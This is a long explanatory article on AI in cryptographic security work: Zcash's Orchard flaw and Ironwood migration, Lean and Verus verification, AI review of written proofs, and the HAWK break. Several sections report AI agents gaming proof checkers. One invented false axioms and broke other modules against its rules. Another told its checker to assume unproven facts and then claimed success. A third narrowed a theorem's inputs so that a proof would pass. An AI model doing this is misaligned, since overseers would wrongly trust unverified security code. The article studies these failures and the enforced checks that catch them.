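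Cloudflare has the same problem with AI reports about its own code. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview and other models on more than fifty of the company's repositories. Findings hedged with words like "possibly" vastly outnumbered solid ones, and each hedged finding took time to dismiss. Mythos produced fewer of these and more working tests. Cloudflare also had a second agent, with a different model and prompt, try to disprove each finding. This agent could not report bugs of its own, and it removed much of the noise.

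For shared libraries, Cloudflare added a step that might have corrected some of the ratings in CIRCL. For each program that uses the library, an agent traces whether an attacker's input can reach the bug. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage of its process. The agents can trace only programs whose code they can read, so this step cannot determine how dangerous a bug is for every user of a public library.

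Anthropic (2026) reports figures for its scans of open-source software, which include cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL and wolfSSL as well as many unrelated projects. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real.

That rate is far better than the accounts from zkSecurity and Cloudflare suggest, but it may not apply to the unreviewed findings, because Anthropic prioritises severe ones for review. The count also includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic does not give a separate rate for cryptographic code.

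The security firms agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 88% of 1,868 cases, while the maintainers of CIRCL and bron-crypto agreed in three of eleven. Claude was less reliable when it rated findings critical, and the firms kept that rating for 170 of 302, or 56%. Anthropic notes that maintainers often apply their own projects' rules, which Claude cannot see. Maintainers also have a backlog. By November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to them and knew of patches for 629.

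## Computer-checked proofs at Miden and Zcash

An audit that finds seven bugs may have missed an eighth, and one that finds none, like the Mythos review of Zcash, is even harder to interpret. Formal verification aims at a stronger result, a computer-checked proof that code or a circuit meets a written specification. Many teams do this in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, accepts or rejects every proof. Experts don't have to spend time on rejected proofs, so AI can produce proofs in bulk without the backlog that slowed zkSecurity and Cloudflare. But people still have to check that the theorem being proved is the right one.

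Axiom, which verifies parts of OpenVM in Lean, divides the work into three steps. Extraction derives a model from the production code, specification defines what the system should do, and proving establishes that the model meets the specification. The faulty division circuit from the first section shows what can go wrong. In that example, the circuit divides 17 by 5 in a field of 101 elements, and its only constraint is a = q·b + r.

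| Theorem about every pair (q, r) that passes | Provable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q is the quotient and r is the remainder | No, because (2, 7) passes | Would rule out the bug |
| 5q + r equals 17 in the field | Yes | None, because it repeats the constraint |
| If r < 5 and q ≤ 19, then q is the quotient and r is the remainder | Yes | None, unless something else enforces the two conditions |

The model can also be wrong. If its author included both r < b and q ≤ 19 out of habit, the theorem in the top row would hold for the model but not for the real circuit.

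### Tools and proofs for Miden

In late 2025, the developers of Miden, a new zkVM, asked Trail of Bits to review parts of it before launch. The review included Miden's core library, a set of cryptographic routines in an assembly language the auditors had never seen. Because the code was unfinished, the auditors had six months to prepare. They spent the time having AI agents build the tools they wanted, as Dahlgren (2026) describes in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*.

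Miden is a stack machine, so each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack of values and puts the result back there. The sequence "5, 3, multiply, 2, add" leaves 15 on the stack after the multiplication and 17 at the end. The instruction "add" does not specify which numbers to add, so a reader has to remember everything on the stack. Within a few days, Claude built a working prototype of an editor extension that lets a reviewer jump between definitions and see what each instruction does to the stack.

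A decompiler goes further and translates the assembly into readable pseudocode, so the example would become 5·3 + 2. This was the largest of the tools, with more than 100 AI-written changes over several months. Most routines in the library don't declare how many values they take or return. A loop may also leave more values on the stack after each pass, so "the third value from the top" refers to something different every time. Trail of Bits therefore had the agents decompile a limited part of the language correctly and skip the rest. Claude planned and wrote the code, and Codex reviewed it. After each new feature, agents compared the output for randomly chosen routines with the original assembly, and every mismatch became a permanent test.

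The agents also built a static analyser. In a zkVM, such a tool can trace the values a prover supplies and look for routines that use any of them unchecked, as OpenVM's pairing library did.

Trail of Bits found an error of this type. A malicious prover could have used an unvalidated input to forge signatures in the post-quantum scheme Falcon and steal money from Miden accounts. Dahlgren credits the custom tools as a group, so it is unclear how much each contributed or whether the auditors could have found the flaw by reading the code.

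For the parts of the library that seemed correct, the agents wrote a Lean model of the program that executes Miden's instructions, which lets an auditor prove that a routine gives the right answer for every input. Testing every input is often impossible. For example, one routine combines two 128-bit numbers, so it has 2²⁵⁶ possible pairs of inputs. The 95 resulting machine-checked correctness proofs cover a large component of the core library. However, they apply only to the execution of instructions, so they would all still hold if the circuit that proves the execution lacked a constraint for one instruction.

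### Ironwood and the test for counterfeits

Zcash needed to know whether its repaired circuit was sound and whether anyone had used the old flaw to counterfeit coins. Formal verification can help only with the first question, because a theorem about the new code can't show whether existing coins are counterfeit. Zcash relied on the turnstile for the second.

On 28 July 2026, Zcash opened a new shielded pool called Ironwood and closed Orchard to deposits and internal transfers. Owners can now only move their coins out of Orchard, and they need updated wallets to do so. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* reports that Ironwood uses the same repaired circuit as Orchard. The new pool differs in that none of its coins date from the period when the flaw was open, and every coin that arrives from Orchard has to pass through the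 public accounting.

According to Galaxy Research, the research arm of the investment firm Galaxy Digital, Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC at the time of the upgrade, worth roughly $1.7 billion. The turnstile will let no more than that amount leave Orchard, so any counterfeiting would become visible only when nearly all of it had been withdrawn and the network rejected a withdrawal larger than the remaining balance.

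By 30 July, Ironwood held between 410,000 and 413,000 ZEC, and about 3.29 million remained in Orchard. Galaxy puts the share that had moved at roughly 11%, but Orchard's balance had fallen by only about 370,000 ZEC, or 10%, so some of Ironwood's coins may have come from elsewhere. With nine-tenths of the coins still in Orchard, these figures cannot show whether any are counterfeit.

Galaxy also points out that users have a reason to leave the old pool quickly, since the last to leave will bear any shortfall. But those who move early will have less privacy, because the new pool hides its users among each other and will have fewer of them at first.

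Even if Orchard emptied with no excess withdrawals, that would not prove that nobody had ever used the flaw, although Galaxy predicts it would. Over four years, some owners have almost certainly lost their keys, and their coins will never move. If they lost 50,000 ZEC and a counterfeiter withdrew 50,000, the balance would reach zero without the turnstile rejecting anyone. A completely empty pool would be suspicious, because a pool with no counterfeits should end with some coins left over. Outsiders would not know whether those coins were lost or their owners just hadn't moved them yet. The migration could expose large-scale counterfeiting, but it can't rule out a small amount.

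### The Lean proof of balance integrity

Project Tachyon, a group that develops Zcash's shielded protocol, led an effort to prove that the repaired design has no hidden counterfeiting bug. On 7 July, The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) quoted Zooko Wilcox as saying the proof was close, and Galaxy described Ironwood as formally verified when it opened three weeks later. Three teams worked on the proof, which contains more than 2,700 theorems in Lean, though that number mostly reflects how they divided the argument. The important theorem is the top-level one on balance integrity, the property that nobody can create coins inside the pool out of nothing.

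Balance integrity depends on several smaller facts. Every spent coin must already be in the ledger's Merkle tree. Each coin must have exactly one valid nullifier, so that nobody can spend it twice, and the amounts going in and out must match. The old circuit did not guarantee that each coin had only one valid nullifier. Anyone who had tried to prove this property for a faithful model of the circuit would have failed, and would probably have discovered the missing constraint.

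The matching of amounts also shows why the result needs cryptographic assumptions. Orchard hides an amount v in a commitment v·V + r·R, where V and R are fixed points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number. Commitments can be added, so the network can check that hidden amounts balance without seeing them. But if someone found a number k for which R = k·V, they could present one commitment as several different amounts. The proof must assume that finding k is infeasible, which Lean cannot check. If a mathematician or a quantum computer found k, the theorem would still be valid but would no longer protect the coins.

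Project Tachyon said that AI-assisted proof generation had cut years of work to weeks. Results elsewhere make this plausible. Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report in *ShannonProver* that their agents proved the security of one standard encryption scheme in two hours, where experts had needed a few weeks. Another scheme took about five hours, compared with an estimated few months for people. In both cases, a human expert had written the specification and the main theorem, and the agents supplied the intermediate steps and the proofs.

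zkSecurity has published the clearest account of the AI's limitations in the Zcash work. During its one-week audit for the Tachyon Foundation in June, two consultants produced an early Lean proof of the whole Orchard circuit. The proof has no gaps and only one axiom (a statement accepted without proof), which gives the number of points on one of Zcash's curves. But a language model had helped translate the circuit from Rust into Lean, and no program checked that the two versions matched, so the auditors acknowledged that they could have verified a different circuit by accident. They also had not reviewed every specification the AI wrote.

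They found that a component of Orchard that hashes messages leaves part of its output unconstrained when the message is empty. The AI could not prove the Lean version sound for empty messages, so it changed the input type to exclude them, and the proof then succeeded. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so the flaw did not put its coins at risk. But anyone who checked only that the proof succeeded would have missed a flaw in the component that could affect other projects that reuse it.

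zkSecurity nevertheless believed that its process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the circuit as a whole. The original Orchard error, a call to a function that left its value unconstrained, is a hard test of that belief. A translator, human or AI, who wrote down what the code was meant to do could have supplied the missing constraint without noticing. The developer oxarbitrage, in *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, describes six collections of Lean proofs that reach from the elliptic curves up to the Halo 2 components used in Orchard. The proofs had no gaps and were already online before Hornby found the flaw, yet they did not bring it to light.

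The remedy is to extract the model mechanically from the real circuit. zkSecurity was already working with the Tachyon Foundation on a version that a program checks against Halo 2's own constraints, while people review the specifications at every level. zkSecurity's *Audit Reports* also lists a 4 September report on "adversarial testing" of Ironwood's formal verification.

### The agent that invented axioms

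A model that is free to adjust a theorem can also make it false. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) documented this in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, using CryptoProver, a system in which an AI agent writes proofs about existing code. (Chuyue Sun of Stanford is not the Yi Sun who announced the Starknet bug.) They tested it on Curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library used by the messaging app Signal. Three people had spent five months verifying the library. The researchers removed the proofs but kept the code, specifications and approved axioms, then asked the agent to fill the resulting 1,178 gaps.

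An early version of CryptoProver ran for a total of 52 hours and cost $1,452. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the individual claims that Verus, the proof checker, had to verify. The researchers audited the result by hand and found that 11 of the "proofs" rested on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. Most of the problems came from statements that made a claim about an output without tying it to an input, like declaring that y is the square of x for any x and y. An under-constrained circuit has the same defect. Another five proofs passed in their own module but broke proofs in neighbouring ones.

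Even sixteen bad results among more than a thousand matter, because every theorem that relies on a false axiom loses its guarantee. The checker's output for each module did not show which theorems were affected.

The agent's prompt had forbidden adding axioms, damaging other modules, and changing the specification. A program enforced only the last of these rules. The agent followed that rule through all 451 rounds and broke the other two. Sun and colleagues conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions", where a gate is an automatic check outside the agent's control.

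In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so lack of ability was not the main cause. Every invented axiom that the researchers could trace came from a long session in which the agent kept rereading its own accumulated work.

They added more gates, for a total of eight. These reject new axioms, recheck every file the agent has edited and stop it from reading the original proofs in the project's version history. They also started a new session for each attempt and made the task harder by requiring the agent to write the internal specifications as well.

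| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes | Proofs | Proofs and internal specifications |
| Rules enforced by software | One | Eight |
| Running time | 52.2 hours | 11.4 hours |
| API cost | $1,452 | $467 |
| Result | 97.1% reported, with 16 bad proofs found by audit | 2,031 checks passed, no errors |

People still supplied the specifications of the public functions and a library of trusted facts. The later version ran on Claude Fable 5, and if the original proofs were in that model's training data, no gate could have removed what it had learned from them. A second experiment avoids this problem because CryptoProver verified RustCrypto's implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, which had no earlier proof. That result covers only the portable code, not the faster versions for particular processors.

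Ma and colleagues argue that letting an AI search for proofs is safe because the checker rejects every invalid attempt. CryptoProver shows that this argument holds only if the agent cannot change what the checker accepts without proof. Verus worked correctly on the 11 proofs, because it is designed to accept axioms.

### Defects that survived the prover

Even without cheating, a valid proof can cover too little. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents, using GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. The software included encryption, several secure-connection protocols and a messaging program. The checker, GNATprove, confirmed 49,280 proof obligations (the individual facts it needs to establish), but the code still had defects.

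One was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The encoder met every proof obligation and matched the official test values for that version. The test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

Another was in SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The opening handshake worked because it does not use the resulting keys, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. A test between two copies of the agent's program would have missed the error, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

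For FrodoKEM and SSH, the agents had proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as numerical overflow. Nobody had tried to prove that the encoder or the key derivation computed the right result, so Philipp's description of the FrodoKEM case as a correct proof of a wrong specification is a little misleading. A complete specification, copied correctly from the standard, would have exposed both errors. These cases are therefore stronger evidence against using the word "verified" loosely than against formal verification.

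Philipp's agents also looked for ways around the checker. When one could not prove some facts about a key-agreement scheme, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent began excluding code from verification instead. Banning exclusions automatically was impractical because some code, such as network access, has to be excluded, so a person had to review them. CryptoProver's case was easier because software could reject every new axiom.

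Philipp estimates that the approach needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand, but the estimate comes from a single comparison between six hours of supervision and six weeks of work by a junior developer. The proofs could not cover some properties, including timing. Code can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes to run, so Philipp measured timing with separate tests.

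### Code outside the proof

In a blockchain, the verified circuit is usually one part of a larger program. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (this-vishalsingh, 2026) praises the project's Lean proofs but reports three bugs in the neighbouring Fiat–Shamir code. One let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. According to Axiom, some circuits in Starknet's stwo also had Lean proofs when the June 2026 refactor introduced a critical bug into the verifier.

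Zcash is similarly exposed. Its nodes add and subtract coin amounts in ordinary Rust code, which a proof about the circuit does not cover. Runtime Verification's *Grant Application* proposes to verify this arithmetic in zebra and warns that an error there could create or destroy ZEC. StarkWare's *Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool* (2026) describes Lean proofs for another private payment system. The proofs cover the protocol's rules, but the contract that implements those rules has only been audited.

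According to the Ethereum Foundation, a reader of the Lean proofs for the SP1 zkVM must trust, among other things, the official model of the RISC-V processor, the software that extracts SP1's constraints into Lean, and the theorem statements with their axioms. Some developers try to make such statements easier to review. *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, presents the definitions and theorems behind a protocol whose Lean proofs Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 mostly wrote. It warns that people must check whether the definitions and theorems match the research paper, and that nothing guarantees they match any implementation.

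Compilers are another source of doubt, because a proof about source code does not cover errors made in translating it into machine code. Two projects avoided this problem in late 2026 by verifying the machine code directly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal's software. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. If the proof checker is correct, people need to examine only the specifications and processor rules on which the proofs depend, which are about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total.

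Lean's kernel has also had bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents have been very effective at finding them, and links to two reports of such bugs from August, shortly after Ironwood opened. An ordinary proof is unlikely to depend on a kernel bug by accident, but CryptoProver's and Philipp's experiences suggest that the risk is greater with an agent that keeps trying different approaches until the checker accepts one.

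Lean now includes four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved it consistent, so that programming mistakes in the kernel can't let it accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler. Its developers made a Rust version, con-ron, because two different compilers are unlikely to have the same error. Con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds, so rechecking an existing proof takes very little time.

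## Finding errors in written security proofs

Most cryptographic designs come with a security proof written for people, not a Lean proof that a computer could recheck. These written proofs are often many pages long, and perhaps only a few specialists read them closely before others build on them. An error can then spread. Several other cryptocurrencies relied on the same published paper as Zcash and had the same counterfeiting flaw. AI models can read these papers too, but a mistake in an argument is harder to confirm than a bug in code.

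### How a reduction works

A security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. This kind of argument, called a reduction, does not establish outright that nobody can break the scheme.

Orchard's commitments, v·V + r·R for an amount v and a random number r, give a short example. Suppose a cheat opens the same commitment both as 10 coins with r = 7 and as 30 coins with r = 3. Then

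10·V + 7·R = 30·V + 3·R,

so 4·R = 20·V, and R = 5·V. The cheat has revealed the number k = 5 for which R = k·V. For two openings (v, r) and (v′, r′), the same calculation gives

k = (v − v′)/(r′ − r).

Finding k means solving the discrete logarithm problem on the curve, so the fraud is infeasible if that problem is. The proof also has to rule out division by zero, which is easy here because two openings with the same r would have the same amount.

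Longer proofs have the same parts. A definition states what counts as a break, often as a game that the attacker tries to win. An assumption states that some problem is hard to solve. A reduction turns a successful attacker into a method for solving that problem, and a calculation bounds how often the method works.

In the commitment example, the reduction works every time the cheat succeeds. Other reductions have to guess something, such as which of 2²⁰ signatures the attacker will forge, and so work only once for every 2²⁰ successful attacks. If the hard problem has 128 bits of security, a proof of this kind guarantees only 108 bits for the scheme. A mistake in this calculation can leave users with less security than the designers advertised, even if the rest of the argument is correct.

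### Why an expert has to judge

A test can provide much of the evidence that a bug in code is real. Chaliasos and Pham needed only a quick check of the OpenVM bug because zkao had supplied a small proof of concept. Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* that an auditor of a written proof has no comparable signal, such as a crash. An expert has to reason through the assumptions, games, reductions and probability bounds.

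The expert also has to decide how much a gap matters. The authors may have left out a step because they thought it was obvious. The gap may also be real but fixable in a few lines, or it may invalidate the proof of the main theorem. Even then, the scheme could be secure, because a failed proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

Some mathematical errors are easier to confirm than others. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google model refuted a conjecture about assigning items to buyers as they arrive. The model constructed a case with three items and two buyers in which one quantity was 122.6/6, above the conjectured maximum of 121.8/6. Anyone with patience can check that arithmetic. The same paper covers a cryptographic case that no calculation could settle.

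### The withdrawn claim about NP

Guan and Yogev (2025) submitted *SNARGs for NP from LWE* to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post papers before peer review, on 26 December 2025. They have since renamed it *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*.

A SNARG is a SNARK with a weaker guarantee. An accepted proof shows that the statement is true, but not that the prover knows a witness. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so a SNARG for all of NP would cover practically any computation an application might need to prove.

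LWE (learning with errors) is the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. If the secret numbers are 7 and 4 and arithmetic is modulo 101, then 12·7 + 30·4 equals 2, but an LWE equation might give 3. Trial and error can solve a puzzle this small, but with hundreds of unknowns, the usual method of combining equations makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. Cryptographers expect LWE to be hard even for quantum computers. Guan and Yogev assumed a strong form of this hardness, in which LWE is hard even for attackers who run far longer than an efficient algorithm would.

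Earlier SNARGs for NP relied on something more questionable than LWE. Some treated a hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. Others relied on assumptions that nobody can test by computation, or on a method of scrambling programs that is far too complex to use. *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) built SNARGs from LWE, but only for problems in which every false statement has a refutation in propositional logic. A construction from LWE that covered all of NP was therefore a major result, and cryptographers celebrated it, according to *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026).

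Guan and Yogev started from a design by Silvio Micali. The prover writes a long proof in a format that spreads any error across so many places that a verifier needs to read only a few random positions. The prover then commits to the proof with a short value, hashes the commitment to choose the positions (the Fiat–Shamir method) and reveals only those.

If the statement is false, a few choices of positions will still look right, and a cheating prover succeeds if the hash outputs one of them. Cryptographers can use LWE to build hash functions that avoid a small set of bad outcomes, provided the commitment determines that set. But a short commitment cannot determine a long proof, because there are far more long proofs than short commitments.

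Guan and Yogev's solution was the "shadow", a short digest of the long proof that keeps enough information to determine the verifier's decision. The commitment only had to fix the shadow, because that would also fix the bad outcomes.

### What the Gemini model found

Computing a shadow involves a random number. The paper's definition required perfect consistency, meaning that two valid proofs sharing the same local view must have the same shadow for every random number. The construction made the shadows match only with high probability.

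For example, if there are a million possible random numbers and the two shadows match for all except number 777, a random draw finds a match 99.9999% of the time. Consistency still isn't perfect, and a cheater would look for 777. The soundness proof assumed that opening a commitment left exactly one possible shadow, which wasn't true with a bad random number.

A few days after the paper appeared, Guan announced on X that it contained a bug the two authors did not know how to fix. They later removed the claim. AI's role became public in February 2026, when Woodruff, Guan and Yogev described the episode in the Google paper.

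Google's researchers had given the preprint to an internal model as an experiment. Most of the work in the Google paper used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. For the SNARG paper, the prompt made the model:

1. write a review that looked only for errors and possible improvements;
2. check that review for invented problems and verify each derivation;
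3. revise the review;
4. check it again, this time also making sure that it covered the whole paper and its appendices;
5. produce a final version.

The model also had to mark any gap and could call a proof complete only if it had verified every step. Google had used this approach to give preliminary feedback to authors submitting papers to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

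The final review identified the mismatch and argued that it was fatal. Zhengzhong Jin, who had co-written the 2024 result on LWE, and another cryptographer, Aayush Jain, then examined the paper and the model's critique. They agreed that the reduction failed and the main theorem did not hold, and Guan and Yogev accepted this.

The evidence that the proof was wrong is therefore strong. Woodruff and colleagues also write that the gap would let an attacker forge an argument for a false statement, but they give no example of a forgery. The experts' verdict on the proof does not establish whether the construction itself is secure.

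Noticing that a definition requires "every" where a construction achieves "nearly every" takes careful reading more than new mathematics. Many papers contain loose definitions that do no harm, so the harder part of the model's task was understanding the proof well enough to work out that the whole soundness argument depended on the stronger version.

### How much one case can show

Woodruff and colleagues say that simpler prompts often produce superficial reviews or invented errors. But they do not report how a simpler prompt, or another model, did on this paper, so we can't tell how much the five steps contributed. The model may have found the mismatch in its first review, in which case the later rounds mainly removed bad findings.

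Mohnblatt, who writes for zkSecurity, notes that neither the specific model nor the text of the instructions on rigour is public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. The experts also said the model produced "noise", meaning it flagged less relevant issues, though it is unclear whether any of these were false. Mohnblatt asks whether the technique works on a large sample of papers and how often it raises false alarms.

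Google's prompt had one model criticise itself. Tests of zkao at Mohnblatt's own firm suggest a change to this procedure, because a second review seemed to work better when a different agent or model carried it out. Mohnblatt cautions that the cause is unknown and that the effect may not be real.

False alarms matter because serious errors are probably rare and expert review is slow. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers contain a fatal flaw, and that a model catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound papers. It would flag 135 papers, only 40 of which would have a fatal flaw. Lowering the false alarm rate to 2% would reduce the total to 59, including the same 40 flawed papers. That difference could determine whether the tool saves a conference's reviewers any time.

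### A0 and its three books

Zhou and colleagues have tried to turn expert judgement into rules that an AI auditor can learn from. Their system, A0, audits cryptographic proofs. Its reward, the score that measures how well it has done, depends on three written "books":

- The audit playbook guides the search.
- The answerbook lists the reference flaws in each case.
- The grading playbook sets how much credit a reported flaw earns.

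Suppose the withdrawn SNARG paper were a case. The audit playbook might recommend comparing every property that a reduction uses with the property that the paper proved. The answerbook would record the gap between perfect and statistical consistency. The grading playbook would need a rule for partial answers. One auditor might write that the definition of consistency "needs more care", which is true but useless. Another might identify the mismatch but wrongly call it harmless. A grader who simply compared their answers with the answerbook could give both full marks.

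Experts decide cases that the rules do not settle, and their rulings go into the next version of the rules. Without this step, an auditor that found a real but previously unknown flaw would get no credit and might lose points for a false alarm. Learning from such scores would discourage the system from reporting anything new. Zhou and colleagues believe A0 is the first proof-auditing system with explicit reward rules that experts revise in this way.

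Revising the answerbook can introduce its own bias, depending on whose reports the experts read. For example, an answerbook might list ten flaws, of which auditor A finds six and auditor B finds seven. The experts then study A's other reports, accept four as real flaws that B missed, and add them to the book.

| | Original answerbook (10 flaws) | Revised answerbook (14 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 6 found (60%) | 10 found (71%) |
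| Auditor B | 7 found (70%) | 7 found (50%) |

The ranking has reversed even though every ruling was correct. B may also have reported new flaws, but nobody checked. A fair comparison would give the experts both auditors' unexplained reports, without saying who wrote which, and then regrade both auditors under the revised book.

Other biases are harder to correct. If the same people write the search advice and the grading rules, the auditor will get better at finding the flaws they already expect, and the scores will not reflect what it overlooks. An expert who reads a model's fluent argument before forming an opinion may accept a weak finding, which then becomes a reference answer. Both problems would be limited if experts who had not written the playbooks settled the test cases without seeing any model's output. Zhou and colleagues number the versions of their playbooks, so others can at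 least check whether two scores come from the same rules.

*Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* describes a system for checking papers in theoretical computer science and machine learning. The system first maps how the definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another. It then checks individual steps, looks for inconsistencies across the whole document and searches for counterexamples. Such a map seems well suited to finding errors like the one in the SNARG paper, where the definition, the construction and the proof each looked reasonable separately.

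### Catching flaws before they become code

Some flaws in published designs can be tested decisively. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes agents that propose, test and refine candidate weaknesses without human help. Each result includes an exact example of the problem and a control that helps show the example isn't an accident of the test. A researcher then decides whether the result amounts to a break, a lesser defect or a gap in what the designers had covered.

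The workflow found eight published constructions that fail at their stated parameters or do not meet their claims. In one, a commitment that should have fixed a single message could always be opened to any message. In another, a hash function for signatures gave the same output for two readable messages of equal length. An electronic voting protocol was not receipt-free, meaning that voters could prove to someone else how they voted. Three more targets withstood attack, although their guarantees were narrower than a casual reader might think.

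According to Naskrecki, the errors were in how the designers used the underlying hard problems, not in the problems themselves. Some constructions encoded data in a way that destroyed or exposed a relationship they needed to hide. As a simple illustration, a scheme that joins two words before hashing them cannot distinguish "ab" and "c" from "a" and "bc". In other constructions, the security argument used a different probability distribution from the one the designers claimed. This is close to the mistake in the SNARG paper, but here an explicit example could demonstrate the failure.

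These results are better evidence of practical value than the withdrawn claim because they show that AI can find errors in a range of designs and confirm them by computation. However, the eight failures do not give a success rate without the number of designs the agents tried. Earlier models were already reasonably capable. *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark, tested 17 of them, and the best matched experts on routine proofs but struggled with reasoning over many steps.

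Correcting a design on paper is cheap compared with an emergency repair like Zcash's. The saving in the SNARG case was mostly other researchers' time, because a theoretical construction like this one was unlikely to protect anyone's money soon. Guan and Yogev also kept much of their work. Their revision of 27 September 2026 obtains a SNARG for NP from LWE together with a special kind of commitment, which they can so far build only from strong assumptions. Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, took another route in June 2026, but they too needed more than LWE, including a new assumption about how hard certain theorems are to prove. (This is Abhishek Jain, not the Aayush Jain who checked the model's critique.)

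A machine-checked version of the original proof would have exposed the gap, because Lean would not accept "with high probability" where a later step needed "always". Mohnblatt reports that a colleague had already used language models to formalise one of his papers. Experts would still have to review the formal definitions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Louadi, 2026) measured this work for ten results that OpenAI published in August with Lean proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes. The statements that people had to read took up only 55.6 kilobytes, but they contained 218 custom definitions. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing about whether one of the ten proofs established the claimed result.

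## Weaknesses in the mathematics underneath: HAWK, the December disclosures and BN254

Written proofs and Lean proofs are both limited by their assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had helped to weaken one such assumption. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found other weaknesses but kept the details secret, and the Ethereum Foundation warned that the elliptic curve BN254 was no longer secure.

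### Why a correct circuit is not enough

The verifier in a proof system checks a short proof without access to the witness, and relies on cryptography to ensure that only someone with a valid witness could have produced it. An attacker who can defeat the cryptography can forge a proof without a valid witness, even if the constraints are perfect.

In SNARKs with a trusted setup, the participants jointly create a secret number s, publish multiples of a fixed point G on an elliptic curve, such as s·G and s²·G, and then destroy s. Anyone can look up s·G, so only the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem stops an outsider from recovering s. Someone who recovered it could forge proofs, and after the first forgery, further ones under the same parameters would take little computation.

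How hard the problem is depends on the best known method for solving it. Multiplication modulo 101 gives a small example. The powers of 2 run through all 100 non-zero numbers, and the task is to find the x for which 2ˣ = 48. Trying every exponent could take 100 steps. A better method starts by listing the first ten powers:

1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 27, 54, 7.

It then repeatedly divides 48 by 2¹⁰ until the result is on the list. After seven divisions the result is 8, which is 2³, so x = 70 + 3 = 73. This method never takes more than about 20 steps, which is twice the square root of 100.

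The same shortcut works on elliptic curves. BN254 has about 2²⁵⁴ points, so the attack takes about 2¹²⁷ steps, and cryptographers originally expected the curve to provide nearly 128 bits of security. A better attack would reduce the security of every application that uses the curve. Developers would have to move to a larger curve or a different kind of mathematics, because adding a constraint would not fix the problem.

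### HAWK

The best-documented case of an AI model finding a weakness in the underlying mathematics involves HAWK, which is a digital signature scheme, not a proof system. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. It had survived two years of expert review, and nobody had deployed it.

The scheme relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in many dimensions. The secret key is a set of vectors that generates the grid. The public key contains only the vectors' squared lengths and their dot products with one another. In two dimensions, the secret vectors might be (2, 1) and (5, 3). The public key would then be their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and their dot product, 2·5 + 1·3 = 13. Anyone could recover suitable vectors from these three numbers by trial and error. HAWK's main versions use 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions, where its designers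 expected this to be infeasible.

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, Anthropic describes an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

An attacker needs about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts to break a key with 128 bits of security. Halving the security to 64 bits reduces that number to its square root, about 2 × 10¹⁹.

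The withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack is real, because the designers knew the scheme best and had good reason to defend it. The case is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, since a researcher took part. It also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because it is a single success.

The cost, which excludes the researcher's time, was about 500 times the $200 that some reports gave for the Orchard discovery. It works out at nearly $1,700 an hour, so many copies of the model were probably working in parallel. A company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could pay for this, but few hobbyists could.

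### The agencies' two notices

HAWK's designers could examine the attack on their scheme, but outsiders have not been able to examine the weaknesses that AI companies reported to the US government later in the year.

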